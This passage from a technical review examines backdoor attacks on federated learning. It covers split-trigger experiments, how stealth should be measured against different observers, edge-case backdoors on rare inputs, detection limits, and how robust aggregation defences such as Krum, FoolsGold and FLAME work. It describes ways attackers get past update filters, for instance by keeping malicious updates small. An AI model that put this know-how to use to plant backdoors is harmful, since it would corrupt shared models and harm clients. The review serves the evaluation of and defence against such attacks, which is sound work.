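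Both experiments placed pieces of the trigger in the corners, but they used different attacks. Xie and colleagues used a one-time attack, in which each piece had a single scaled injection. Lian and colleagues used unscaled updates, which each attacker could submit about 20 times. In the one-time attack, every later injection nearly replaces the shared model with one from an attacker who never trained on the earlier pieces. Pieces that lie close together may share enough features for a later injection to reinforce an earlier one, while pieces in separate corners may not. Repeated participation would avoid this problem by refreshing every piece. Testing this explanation would require running both kinds of attack with both layouts on the same network.

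The split attack also failed in some of the newer experiments. On the small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, it was about 63 points behind the complete trigger at the end of the attack. Lian and colleagues used only two local training passes on these networks and did not repeat the test with more. An evaluator who wants to test a split attack at its strongest should therefore try more than one layout and amount of local training.

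### How far the results apply

Lian and colleagues tested visible image patches split into four pieces, with 4 or 14 attackers and plain averaging in the undefended runs. They did not test semantic triggers, text, or triggers that the attacker optimises during training. Splitting may work differently in those cases, especially if the pieces have no fixed positions that an evaluator could move apart.

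The evidence for the resource effect is stronger than the evidence about layout. The resource effect appeared in every seed of the planned main experiment. Lian and colleagues added the corner tests, which they describe as exploratory, after seeing the main results. With only five seeds, no single comparison can reach the usual 5% level in a sign test.

The size of the resource effect also depends on the tuning. Lian and colleagues tuned the number of local training passes for four attackers with the complete trigger and did not retune it for the single attacker. A single attacker who trained for longer might have narrowed the gap. On the small networks, changing the number of passes turned a loss of more than 50 points for the split attack into a small gain.

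### A checklist for new papers

Lian and colleagues use their findings to draw up a list of what an evaluation of a multi-client backdoor should report. Readers can use it to check any new paper.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| How many malicious clients does each attack have, and how many take part in each round? | Extra attackers can produce the whole advantage. Forced participation creates rounds that random sampling almost never does. |
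| How many malicious updates, poisoned examples and trigger pixels does each attack use, and what is the updates' total weight? | Equal pixels can hide a fourfold difference in updates. The paper should state whether it matches updates or pixels. |
| Do the same attackers also try the complete trigger, in the same layout? | Only this comparison isolates the effect of splitting. |
| Where are the pieces, how long do the attackers train locally, and did both attacks get the same tuning? | Each of these choices can reverse the result. |
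| What is the success rate of each piece and each combination of pieces? | High success with the complete trigger does not show that the backdoor needs all the pieces. |
| What is the success rate after a stated number of rounds with only honest clients? | Success during the attack is not evidence of persistence. |
| What is main-task accuracy at each of those times? | A collapsed model can have a high attack success rate. |
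| Does the paper give results for each seed and include strong single-client attacks? | Split attacks often either work or fail completely, so a mean can describe no actual run. A weak baseline makes coordination look more useful than it is. |
| If the paper tests a defence, how many malicious updates reach aggregation, and do individual pieces still work? | A defence might stop the complete trigger and leave one of its pieces active. |

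## Deciding whether an attack is stealthy

Papers often call a backdoor stealthy because it leaves main-task accuracy almost unchanged. This assumes that the server's operator judges the model by accuracy alone and cannot notice such a small drop. Accuracy figures from an experiment can show that the drop is small, but they don't support either assumption.

### What the operator can see

Some operators cannot monitor accuracy because they have no clean, labelled test data. Dao and colleagues, whose server has none, argue that defences which rely on such data contradict the privacy guarantees of federated learning. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, raise the same privacy concern about defences that need clean data representative of all clients. An operator without test data could miss a 30-point fall in accuracy until users complained, so a one-point fall does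 not measure how well the attack is hidden.

The experimenter often has data that the operator lacks. In *STAIN-FL*, the threat model assumes the server has no access to ground-truth labels, but the experiment measures stealth on 380 labelled videos that the server holds.

Other operators can see more than accuracy. If the server reads individual updates, it can compare them and reject the odd ones. Chen and colleagues list the features of 14 federated learning platforms and conclude that more than half of the industrial ones do not use secure aggregation. Four of the nine industrial platforms offer it. Three of the other five, however, offer homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, which can also let a server add up updates without reading them. The remaining two are simulators. Only two of the nine have a listed defence against poisoning, so many operators may monitor only accuracy.

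Chen and colleagues also criticise papers that infer stealth from an attack's success against one chosen defence. They propose using the mean and spread of main-task accuracy late in training instead, but this only shows whether an attack would escape the notice of an operator who tests the model on ordinary inputs.

Lian and colleagues distinguish the signal that a defence observes from what it protects. An attack can be invisible in one signal and obvious in another, so it is stealthy only relative to a particular observer, and each observer requires a different measure.

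| Observer | What the observer needs | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who tests the shared model | Clean, labelled data | Fall in main-task accuracy, beside its normal variation |
| Server that compares updates | Readable individual updates | Distance or similarity between malicious and honest updates |
| Server that filters updates | Readable individual updates | Acceptance rate and false positive rate |
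| Auditor who searches the model for triggers | The model, and usually some clean data | Share of backdoored models found, and share of clean models wrongly flagged |
| Client with unusual data | Its own labelled examples | Accuracy on that client's data |

The acceptance rate is the share of malicious updates that a defence lets into aggregation, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates that it rejects. The two should be reported together because a filter that rejects every update has a perfect acceptance rate of zero.

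Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of attack could evade one defence but not another. Their attacker poisoned its data but did not disguise its update. On CIFAR-10, the attack rarely got past Krum or Multi-Krum, which keep only updates that lie close to the others. It succeeded against norm clipping and against RFA, which replaces the average with a median-like centre. On a set of tweets, it got past Multi-Krum but not Krum.

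### How small a fall accuracy monitoring can detect

*STAIN-FL* calls an attack stealthy if mean accuracy during the attack is less than 5 percentage points below the mean of the five rounds before the attack. This threshold is meant to exceed the normal swings of 2 to 3 points between rounds. An attacker who poisoned only some rounds lowered accuracy by 1.66 points under FedAvg and 1.03 points under FedProx, a variant that discourages local models from moving far from the shared one. When the attacker poisoned every round, accuracy fell by 7.51 and 4.23 points. The test set has 380 videos, so each video is worth 0.26 points and the two smallest falls amount to about six and four videos.

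The 5-point threshold compares a mean over many rounds with the variation of single rounds, although means vary less. Suppose accuracy in each round varies independently with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the mean of b rounds before the attack and m rounds during it then has a standard error of

σ √(1/m + 1/b)

The table uses σ = 2.5 points and shows how many standard errors a fall of 1 or 4 points equals. Two standard errors is a common minimum for treating a difference as real.

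| Rounds before the attack | Rounds during it | Standard error | Fall of 1 point | Fall of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.74 points | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.21 points | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.65 points | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.35 points | 2.8 | 11.3 |

A one-point fall is hard to detect even in a 30-round mean. It reaches two standard errors only with about 50 rounds in both the baseline and the later period, and even then about half of such falls would measure below that threshold by chance. With only five baseline rounds, no amount of later data would be enough, because the standard error cannot drop below 1.12 points.

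A 4-point fall in main-task accuracy counts as stealthy under the 5-point rule, but an operator who averaged over 30 rounds would probably notice it. The attack in *STAIN-FL* lasted about 30 rounds. Its two smallest falls are hard to detect even with averaging, but the 4.23-point fall is hard to detect only when looking at single rounds.

Real monitoring is less precise than the formula suggests, because each round starts from the model that the last one produced. If the correlation between successive rounds is 0.5, for example, 30 rounds carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. Accuracy may also be rising as training continues, which can offset a fall caused by the attack. A researcher can rerun the same seed without the attack and compare the two runs, but an operator has only one run. The researcher can therefore find a real fall in accuracy that no operator could have seen.

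Averaging accuracy over many rounds can also hide a brief drop. If a scaled update cuts accuracy by 20 points for one round and honest training then restores it, the 30-round mean falls by only 0.67 points, although the drop is obvious in the round itself. An alarm set at three standard deviations (7.5 points here) would catch it. If the variation follows a normal distribution, that alarm would go off by chance about once in 1,000 rounds, compared with about 23 times at two standard deviations. Chen and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that a realistic attacker does not scale its updates, because the damage to accuracy reveals the attack.

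### Backdoors on rare natural inputs

Some backdoors barely affect accuracy, however precisely the operator measures it. Wang and colleagues studied edge-case backdoors, which make a model misclassify natural but rare inputs. In their definition, every input x in the attacker's set has probability P(x) ≤ p, where p is small but greater than zero. They exclude inputs with zero probability because a detector can more easily recognise them as foreign to the data.

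Their CIFAR-10 attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck". For handwritten digits, the attacker labelled sevens from old Swedish church records as "1". Both are semantic triggers, like the green cars.

Again, misclassifying such inputs can directly lower accuracy by no more than their share of the test set. If ten of 10,000 test inputs are of this kind, the loss is at most 0.1 percentage points. Under the assumptions of the table above, detecting a fall of that size at two standard errors would take accuracy measurements from 5,000 rounds before the attack and 5,000 during it.

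In the experiments, the backdoor had no direct effect on test accuracy because CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes. An evaluator therefore needs a separate set of these rare inputs to measure attack success, and ten images would be too few.

The harm falls mainly on clients who have such inputs. If a tenth of one client's photographs show these planes, that client could lose 10 points of accuracy while overall accuracy hardly changes. Wang and colleagues measure such differences with the accuracy parity ratio, the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest. A ratio of 1 means the model is equally accurate for all clients. If the lowest accuracy is 45% and the highest is 90%, the ratio is 0.5.

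Honest clients with the same rare inputs weaken the backdoor, because they train on the correct labels. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving half of the rare examples to about 2% of the honest clients. The attack became less effective but still worked fairly well. It weakened further when about 5% of the honest clients held 90% of the examples. Experiments in which only the attacker has the rare inputs therefore measure something close to the attacker's best case.

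A filter that inspects updates may reject the attacker's, but it may also reject those from honest clients with similar data. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, ten honest clients held some of the Southwest photographs with correct labels, and Krum never accepted an update from any of them. If the evaluator checked only the attacker, an acceptance rate of zero would look like a complete success.

### Theoretical limits on detection

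Wang and colleagues also prove three results about how well backdoors can hide. One connects them to adversarial examples, inputs that a small deliberate change causes a model to misclassify. Suppose that for each of k chosen inputs, a change of size less than ε would make the network give the attacker's label. Under certain conditions, someone could instead change the weights of one layer so that the network gives that label for the unchanged inputs and still classifies the ordinary data correctly. The size of the change in weights is at most

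ε √k / ρ

Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's outputs for all the examples. It is close to zero when the layer's output for one example is almost a linear combination of its outputs for others. With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and ρ = 2, the change is at most 0.5. A server that looks only for large updates might not notice a change this small. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the change, which is high when the network's internal representations of the chosen inputs resemble those of ordinary inputs. This is one reason rare inputs suit an attacker.

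One of the theorem's conditions is demanding, although Wang and colleagues describe them as mild. The layer's outputs for all the examples must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many units in the layer as there are examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a fully connected layer would need at least 50,000 units. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, so a malicious client would still have to find them and preserve their effect when the server averages the clients' updates.

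Checking that a network gives the correct answer for every possible input is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. But this result is about the hardest cases, and it assumes that an auditor has a function that supplies all the correct answers. An auditor who only wants to find one suspicious pattern has a different and possibly easier task.

The last result is that a backdoor can be hard to find by following gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input alters the output fastest. Wang and colleagues construct a network whose backdoor occupies an extremely small region of the input space. The network behaves correctly outside that region, so its gradients there don't indicate where the backdoor is. If the region takes up a trillionth of the space, the chance that any of a million random starting points lands in it is about one in a million.

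That proof assumes evenly spread data and a purpose-built network, so it does not show that every backdoor is so well hidden. Lian and colleagues ran a gradient-based trigger search on 30 models backdoored with visible patch triggers, and the search produced a pattern with a 99% success rate on every one. An auditor would also need to know how often the search produces such patterns on clean models.

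### Does splitting the trigger hide the updates?

Xie and colleagues claimed that their distributed attack is stealthier than one with an undivided trigger, because each client's update carries only a piece of the pattern. Part of their evidence is heat maps, which highlight the image areas behind a prediction. When a digit carried only one of the trigger's four bars, the heat map usually looked like that of a clean digit, but when it carried all four, the heat map centred on the trigger. An attacker who shows the model the complete trigger would therefore be easy to spot for anyone who examined heat maps of incoming images.

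The claim about updates is based on runs with two defences, RFA and FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients that repeatedly send similar updates. Xie and colleagues again used forced participation.

The split attack did better under both defences. Under RFA on Tiny-ImageNet, the single attacker failed for at least 80 rounds while the split attack succeeded. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the split attack had a much higher success rate and took effect faster. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, its success rate reached 91.55% in round 30, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker.

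To explain these results, Xie and colleagues reported how far each malicious update lay from RFA's final median and how much weight FoolsGold gave it. The table averages their figures over the split attackers (three on the loan data, four on each of the other datasets).

| Dataset | RFA distance, split | RFA distance, single | FoolsGold weight per split attacker | Total weight, split | Weight, single |
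|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan data | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 1.25 | 2.57 | 1.00 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 168.7 | 196.1 | 0.46 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 230.0 | 431.3 | 0.59 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

The RFA distances are consistent with the claim, since the split attackers were closer to the median on every dataset. But on the loan data, the gap of 0.08 is small compared with standard deviations of about 0.5. Four attackers among ten clients can also pull the median towards themselves more than one attacker can, which would shorten their distances even if splitting had no effect of its own. The paper does not report the distances of honest updates, so we can't tell whether a distance of 1.25 would have looked normal or one of 2.57 suspicious.

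The FoolsGold weights suggest the opposite. On three of the four datasets, the split attackers' average weight was much lower than the single attacker's, meaning that FoolsGold rated them as more suspicious on average. But the weights varied between attackers. On CIFAR-10, one split attacker had a weight of 0.87, above the single attacker's 0.79, and on Tiny-ImageNet two had 0.88 and 0.87, not far below the single attacker's 0.99. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower weights to the similarity between attackers that share a target label. They suggest that the split attack did better anyway because its attackers had more weight in total. On MNIST, their total was about four times the single attacker's weight.

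A single attacker is also a poor test of FoolsGold, which looks for groups of clients that behave alike. The split attackers should be compared with four attackers who all use the complete trigger, but the experiment did not include such a group. Those four might resemble one another even more than the split attackers do, in which case splitting the trigger would help against FoolsGold.

The tests with Multi-Krum and with Bulyan, a stricter related defense, have the same imbalance. The single attacker failed on all four datasets, while three or four split attackers succeeded on some. Lian and colleagues' objection about extra attackers therefore applies to all these comparisons too.

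How well a malicious update blends in also depends on the honest clients. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found that the split attack succeeded more easily against RFA and FoolsGold when clients' data were more uneven. A distance or acceptance rate measured under one distribution of data across clients may not hold under another.

### The filters with equal numbers of attackers

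Lian and colleagues tested four defences against four attackers who each had the complete trigger, and against four who each had one piece of it. The defences were Multi-Krum, clipping with added noise, FLAME (which clusters updates before clipping them and adding noise) and FLTrust (which compares updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data). The server sampled the malicious clients at random, and the trigger had its original compact layout. The table gives attack success at the end of the attack and acceptance rates, averaged over five seeds.

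| Data and defence | Success, complete | Success, split | Accepted, complete | Accepted, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clipping and noise | 66.2% | 2.2% | 100% | 100% |
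| Fashion-MNIST, FLAME | 1.7% | 0.8% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FLTrust | 2.7% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 21.3% |

On CIFAR-10, all three filters accepted a smaller share of updates from the split attackers than from the unsplit ones, and the split attack had a lower success rate under every defence. The two attacks were almost equally successful without a defence (86.4% and 87.0%), so this is good evidence that splitting the compact trigger did not help the attack get past these filters.

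The Fashion-MNIST results are weaker evidence about stealth. The filters accepted more of the split attackers' updates, but the difference was less than three percentage points. With about 80 malicious updates per run, the difference under Multi-Krum was roughly four accepted updates versus six across all five seeds. The large gap in success under clipping and noise is not evidence about stealth, because the split attack often failed on this network even without a defence. On MNIST, every attack in this comparison had a success rate below 0.5%.

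The acceptance rate for malicious updates is hard to interpret without the rate for honest ones. Multi-Krum kept eight of the ten updates in each round here, so random selection would have accepted 80% of the malicious updates. Multi-Krum accepted about 5% or fewer, so they were easy to distinguish from honest updates. The fixed quota also implies that Multi-Krum rejected about 17% of honest updates, since each round contained only 0.4 malicious updates on average.

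The share of malicious updates a defense accepts does not directly determine how often the attack succeeds. FLTrust accepted 63.5% of the complete-trigger updates on CIFAR-10, but the attack succeeded on only 20.6% of triggered images, because FLTrust also rescales updates and weights them by a trust score. Clipping with noise accepts every update by design, so its 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure how suspicious the updates looked. Krum keeps only one update per round, and if it picks the attacker's, the attacker's model becomes the shared model, so even a low acceptance rate can be dangerous.

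Acceptance rates can also depend on small details of the code. In their first CIFAR-10 runs, Lian and colleagues passed batch-normalisation statistics (running averages of a network's internal values) through the defences along with the trained parameters. After they excluded these statistics and repeated the runs, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted rose from about 26% to about 60%.

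None of the attackers in these runs tried to make their updates resemble honest ones. Other published attacks limit how far a malicious model moves from the shared one, or coordinate several clients so that each update looks ordinary but their sum still contains the backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that attackers who kept their updates small enough could get past every defence tested, including the Krum and Multi-Krum filters that had stopped the undisguised attack on CIFAR-10. So a low acceptance rate for undisguised attackers shows only that the filter catches attackers who aren't trying to avoid it.

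## How the main defences work and what they cost

Some defences reject suspicious updates, while others accept every update but limit its influence. A few keep aggregation unchanged and repair the finished model. Most defences can lower main-task accuracy even when nobody attacks, because an honest client with unusual data can look like an attacker.

### Five updates, one of them malicious

Suppose a model has two parameters, and five clients send the updates (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (10, −10). Only the last client is malicious. Ideally, the server would apply the average of the four honest updates, which is (2, 2).

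In a second version, the fourth client has unusual data and honestly sends (−6, 6) instead of (3, 3). A third version keeps this client but replaces the attacker with an ordinary honest client that sends (2, 2). The table shows what each aggregation rule produces, and the sections below explain the rules.

| Rule | One attacker | One attacker, one unusual client | No attacker, one unusual client |
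|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest updates | (2, 2) | (−0.25, 2.75) | (0.2, 2.6) |
| Plain mean | (3.6, −0.4) | (1.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 2.6) |
| Coordinate median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean | (2.3, 1.7) | (1.7, 1.7) | (1.7, 2.0) |
| Geometric median | (2.0, 1.9) | (1.7, 1.6) | (2, 2) |
| Krum | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | (2, 2) | (−0.25, 2.75) | (1.75, 1.75) |
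| Mean after clipping | (1.8, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.8) |

In the first column, the attacker makes the plain mean move the second parameter in the wrong direction, and every other rule limits the damage. The last column has no attacker, so the plain mean is exactly right and every other rule does worse. The coordinate median and Krum give (2, 2) in all three cases, as if the unusual client had never taken part.

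### Medians and trimmed means

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate median takes the middle value. In the first column, the clients' values for the first parameter are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10, so the median is 2. The trimmed mean drops a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With β at 0.2, it drops 1 and 10 and averages 2, 2 and 3.

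Both rules require access to individual updates. The trimmed mean also requires an upper bound on the share of malicious clients, because β must be at least that large.

Let n be the number of clients, f the number that are malicious and s the number of examples per client. Yin and colleagues show that, for a standard class of well-behaved problems, no method can reduce the error in the learned parameters below the order of

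(1/√s) × (f/n + 1/√n)

The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the median if s is not much smaller than n. With 100 clients holding 100 examples each, ten attackers raise the expression from 0.01 to 0.02. The result assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely true in federated learning.

When clients' data differ, a median can stop the model from learning patterns that appear in only a minority of clients' data. Suppose four of ten clients use a certain word and raise its parameter by 1, while the other six leave it unchanged. The mean is 0.4 but the median is 0, so the model makes no progress on that word. The trimmed mean with β at 0.2 gives 0.33, which reduces the progress but doesn't stop it.

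### The geometric median

RFA (robust federated aggregation), which Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) introduced in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, treats each update as a single point. It looks for the point z that minimises

Σ w_i ‖z − u_i‖

where u_i is client i's update, w_i is its weight and ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. Squaring the distances would give the plain mean. Without the square, a distant update has much less pull.

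The server finds z by repeated averaging. It starts from an initial estimate, divides each client's weight by the distance from that estimate to the client's update, and averages the updates with the new weights. In the first column of the table, the estimate starts at the plain mean, (3.6, −0.4), and moves to (2.5, 1.2) after one step and (2.1, 1.5) after three, which is where Pillutla and colleagues stop.

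RFA can run under secure aggregation because each step needs only a weighted sum, but it triples the communication. In this setup, each client must compute its own new weight honestly. Pillutla and colleagues exclude attackers who lie about their weights from the threat model, and note that no method built from such sums can withstand them.

RFA tolerates corrupted updates that make up less than half of the total weight. If the weights depend on the dataset sizes that clients report, an attacker can exceed that limit with few clients by overstating their dataset sizes. RFA's convergence proof covers only a simple regression problem in which all clients have the same data distribution.

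### Krum and Multi-Krum

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single attacker who knows the other updates can set a plain average to any value. The attack works like model replacement, except that the attacker can subtract the honest updates exactly.

Krum selects one update and discards the rest. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the total number of updates and f is the number the server expects to be malicious. It then picks the update with the lowest total. Krum's robustness proof requires 2f + 2 < n. With five clients and one attacker, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours.

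In the first column, the totals are 3 for (2, 1), 3 for (1, 2), 2 for (2, 2), 7 for (3, 3) and 393 for the malicious update, so Krum picks (2, 2). Counting only near neighbours guards against collusion. Otherwise, one attacker could send a very distant update to pull the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones, and another could send an update at that new centre and have it picked.

Versions of Krum differ in how many neighbours they use. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards the f furthest updates instead of f + 1, which gives three neighbours here. In the middle column, this version would choose (1, 2) instead of (2, 2), because each ordinary update's third neighbour is now the unusual client's update. An evaluator should therefore state which version the code implements.

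Krum lowers main-task accuracy even when all clients have similar data because, like model replacement, it gives up the benefit of averaging. Multi-Krum reduces this loss by averaging the m updates with the lowest total squared distance to their nearest neighbours.

With m at 4, Multi-Krum rejects one update. In the middle column it rejects the attacker's, and the result is exactly right. The last column has no attacker, so Multi-Krum rejects the unusual client's update. The middle column's result also depends on the attacker being careless. If the attacker had sent (5, −2), its total would have been 43 and the unusual client's 145, so Multi-Krum would have rejected the honest update instead of the malicious one.

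### Why differing data raise the cost

Any rule would have this problem. Suppose the server knows that one of the five updates in the middle column is malicious. The right answer is (−0.25, 2.75) if the malicious update is (10, −10), and (3.75, −1.25) if it is (−6, 6). The server receives the same five updates in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The two right answers are 5.7 apart, so any answer is at least 2.8 away from one of them.

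Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, express this limit in general form. They define a rule's robustness coefficient as the largest possible value of

‖result − honest mean‖² / (average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean)

The maximum covers every set of updates and every choice of n − f honest updates within it. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 with one attacker among ten clients, 0.75 with three and 2 with four.

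Uneven data weaken the guarantee because they increase the denominator, which is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. Changing one client raises this distance from 1 in the first column of the table to 14.9 in the middle column. With five clients and one attacker, the minimum coefficient is 1/3, so the lowest squared error that any rule could guarantee rises from 0.33 to about 5. The coordinate median's actual squared error rises from 0 to 5.6.

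Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust in this sense. With one attacker among ten clients, they show its coefficient is at most 2.6 if it keeps nine updates, compared with at most 6.6 for Krum. These are upper limits, so the true gap may be different, but they are consistent with the usual finding that Multi-Krum works better.

### Norm clipping and weak noise

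Norm clipping limits how far any one client can move the model. The server chooses a bound c and replaces each update u with

u / max(1, ‖u‖/c)

Clipping leaves updates shorter than c unchanged and shrinks longer ones to length c without changing their direction. In the table, c is the median length of the five updates, 2.83. Clipping turns (10, −10) into (2, −2), but it also shrinks the honest update (3, 3) to (2, 2) and the unusual one, (−6, 6), to (−2, 2). The server may then add a small random number to every parameter to try to weaken what remains of the backdoor.

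If the bound on update length is too low, it shortens honest updates and slows learning, especially from clients with unusual data. Too much noise damages everything the model has learned. The server needs the length of each update but no clean data. Under secure aggregation, which masks individual updates, each client would have to supply a cryptographic proof that its update is short enough.

An early study of this defence is *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019). They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each, and sampled 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens written by certain people as ones. Each of these writers counted as one backdoor task because handwriting differs from person to person. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the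 targeted images.

The attackers used model replacement. A round contained about one attacker on average when 3.3% of clients (113 people) were malicious, and about one every ten rounds when 0.33% (11 people) were. Sun and colleagues compared random sampling with a fixed schedule at the same average rate, and the attack worked slightly better with the fixed schedule.

Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of attackers. Sun and colleagues concluded that success declines once that share falls below 1%, but this boundary is rough because the main comparison has only one value on each side of it. The attack also became harder as the number of backdoor tasks rose from 10 to 50. They attribute this to the model having more exceptions to learn without harming its main task, and to honest clients holding more examples that correct it.

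They then tested clipping against an attacker who knew the bound and stayed within it. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A bound of 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. A bound of 5 did not, but adding noise reduced attack success further without hurting accuracy much. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the noise level, because the text gives 0.025 as the variance and a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the noise is about six times as large.

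Later attacks did not depend on large updates, so they were harder to contain than these results suggested. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) used the same network with a plus-shaped pixel trigger and unscaled updates. On evenly distributed Fashion-MNIST data, attack success stayed at 100% with clipping and noise, even though the clipping bound of 4 was below the typical length of an honest update, about 6.

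The two experiments differ in the share of malicious clients as well as the trigger. Ozdayi and colleagues made 10% of clients malicious, about three times the larger of the two shares in the 2019 study. But the trigger probably matters a great deal, because honest clients can hold correctly labelled sevens, which work against the backdoor, while none of their images contains the plus sign.

### Similarity between clients

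*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, which gives less weight to updates that resemble one another, because attackers who share a goal may send similar updates. It was designed to counter an attacker who creates many fake clients, known as sybils.

The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, then compares the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for totals that point the same way, 0 for totals at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The comparison gives more weight to the parameters that matter most in the model's output layer.

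A client's provisional weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. Before this step, a "pardoning" rule reduces the similarity between two clients for the one that otherwise looks less suspicious, since an honest client may resemble a sybil by chance. The server divides all weights by the largest, so at least one client keeps full weight. It then replaces each weight a with

κ × ( ln( a / (1 − a) ) + 0.5 )

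and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The constant κ controls how sharply the rule separates clients. This last step pushes most weights close to 0 or 1, so that many slightly different sybils cannot add up to a large influence.

FoolsGold needs no clean data and no estimate of the number of attackers. In one test it withstood 990 sybils with only 10 honest clients present. But the server has to read individual updates and recognise clients from round to round. On a network of a million phones, most clients may take part too rarely for the server to build a useful history of them.

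FoolsGold also works badly against a lone attacker. In the first column of the table, the honest updates all point in similar directions and the malicious one does not. With κ at 1, FoolsGold gives the malicious update a weight of 1 and every honest update a weight of 0. The example exaggerates the problem because it uses only two parameters, and honest updates with millions of parameters have far more room to differ. Even so, Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold did worst against single attackers, and in one such test it wrongly penalised an honest client.

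FoolsGold therefore works best when honest clients' data differ, whereas Krum works worse. In tests by Fung and colleagues, Multi-Krum performed especially poorly when each honest client held a single class, because it removed honest clients and kept the sybils. However, FoolsGold can suppress honest clients whose data are alike. If all clients look equally similar, it gives them nearly equal weights and offers little protection, as Ozdayi and colleagues observed on their evenly distributed data.

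### Voting on the direction of each parameter

The robust learning rate (RLR) of Ozdayi and colleagues uses only the signs of the updates to decide how to treat each parameter. For parameter j, the server computes

| Σ sign(u_ij) |

where u_ij is client i's change to that parameter. If the result is at least a threshold θ, the server applies the average as usual. Otherwise it applies the average with its sign reversed. The idea is that attackers and honest clients disagree about the parameters that carry the backdoor, so reversing the change there should remove it.

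In the first column of the table, all five clients raise the first parameter, so its signs sum to 5. Four raise the second and one lowers it, so its signs sum to 3. With θ at 4, the server keeps the first change and reverses the second, so (3.6, −0.4) becomes (3.6, 0.4). The second parameter now moves in the right direction, but the first still moves too far because RLR does not limit the size of the malicious update unless the server adds clipping.

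In the last column, only the unusual client lowers the first parameter, so the server reverses a correct average of 0.2 to −0.2, although nobody is attacking. In the middle column, it reverses both parameters. Such reversals help explain the ten-point loss of main-task accuracy under RLR in the AlignIns paper's experiments, where honest clients often disagreed.

To use RLR, the server must be able to read clients' updates and needs a good estimate of how many clients are malicious to set the threshold θ. If θ is too low, the attackers can reach it with the help of a few honest clients. If it is too high, a few dissenting clients can reverse honest clients' updates. Ozdayi and colleagues report that RLR slows training and suggest switching it on only when the model has nearly converged. Their convergence proof includes an error term that does not shrink with more rounds.

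### Clustering, clipping and noise

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combines three of these ideas. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that the server has no clean data. In each round, the server takes the following steps.

1. It measures the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients' models.
2. It groups the models with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, and requires a cluster to contain more than half of the clients. It discards all models outside that cluster.
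3. It computes S, the median length of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and clips the remaining updates to S.
4. It averages them and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation λS to every parameter.

Each step covers a weakness in another. Scaling an update does not change its direction, so clustering on direction cannot detect the scaling, but clipping limits its effect. Noise is meant to remove backdoors whose updates look normal in both direction and length. The clipping bound S also adjusts during training, because honest updates become shorter and a fixed bound would gradually stop restricting anyone.

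This affects honest clients in every round, even when there is no attack. Almost half of the updates are longer than the median, so clipping shrinks many honest ones. When honest clients' data differ greatly, some of their models may also fall outside the main cluster.

The FLAME paper sets the noise by a formula from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much one person's data can affect a result:

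λ = √( 2 ln(1.25/δ) ) / ε

Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. The paper argues that a sufficiently private model cannot contain a backdoor, because training with or without the poisoned data would give almost the same result. It proves this only for linear models and relies on experiments for neural networks.

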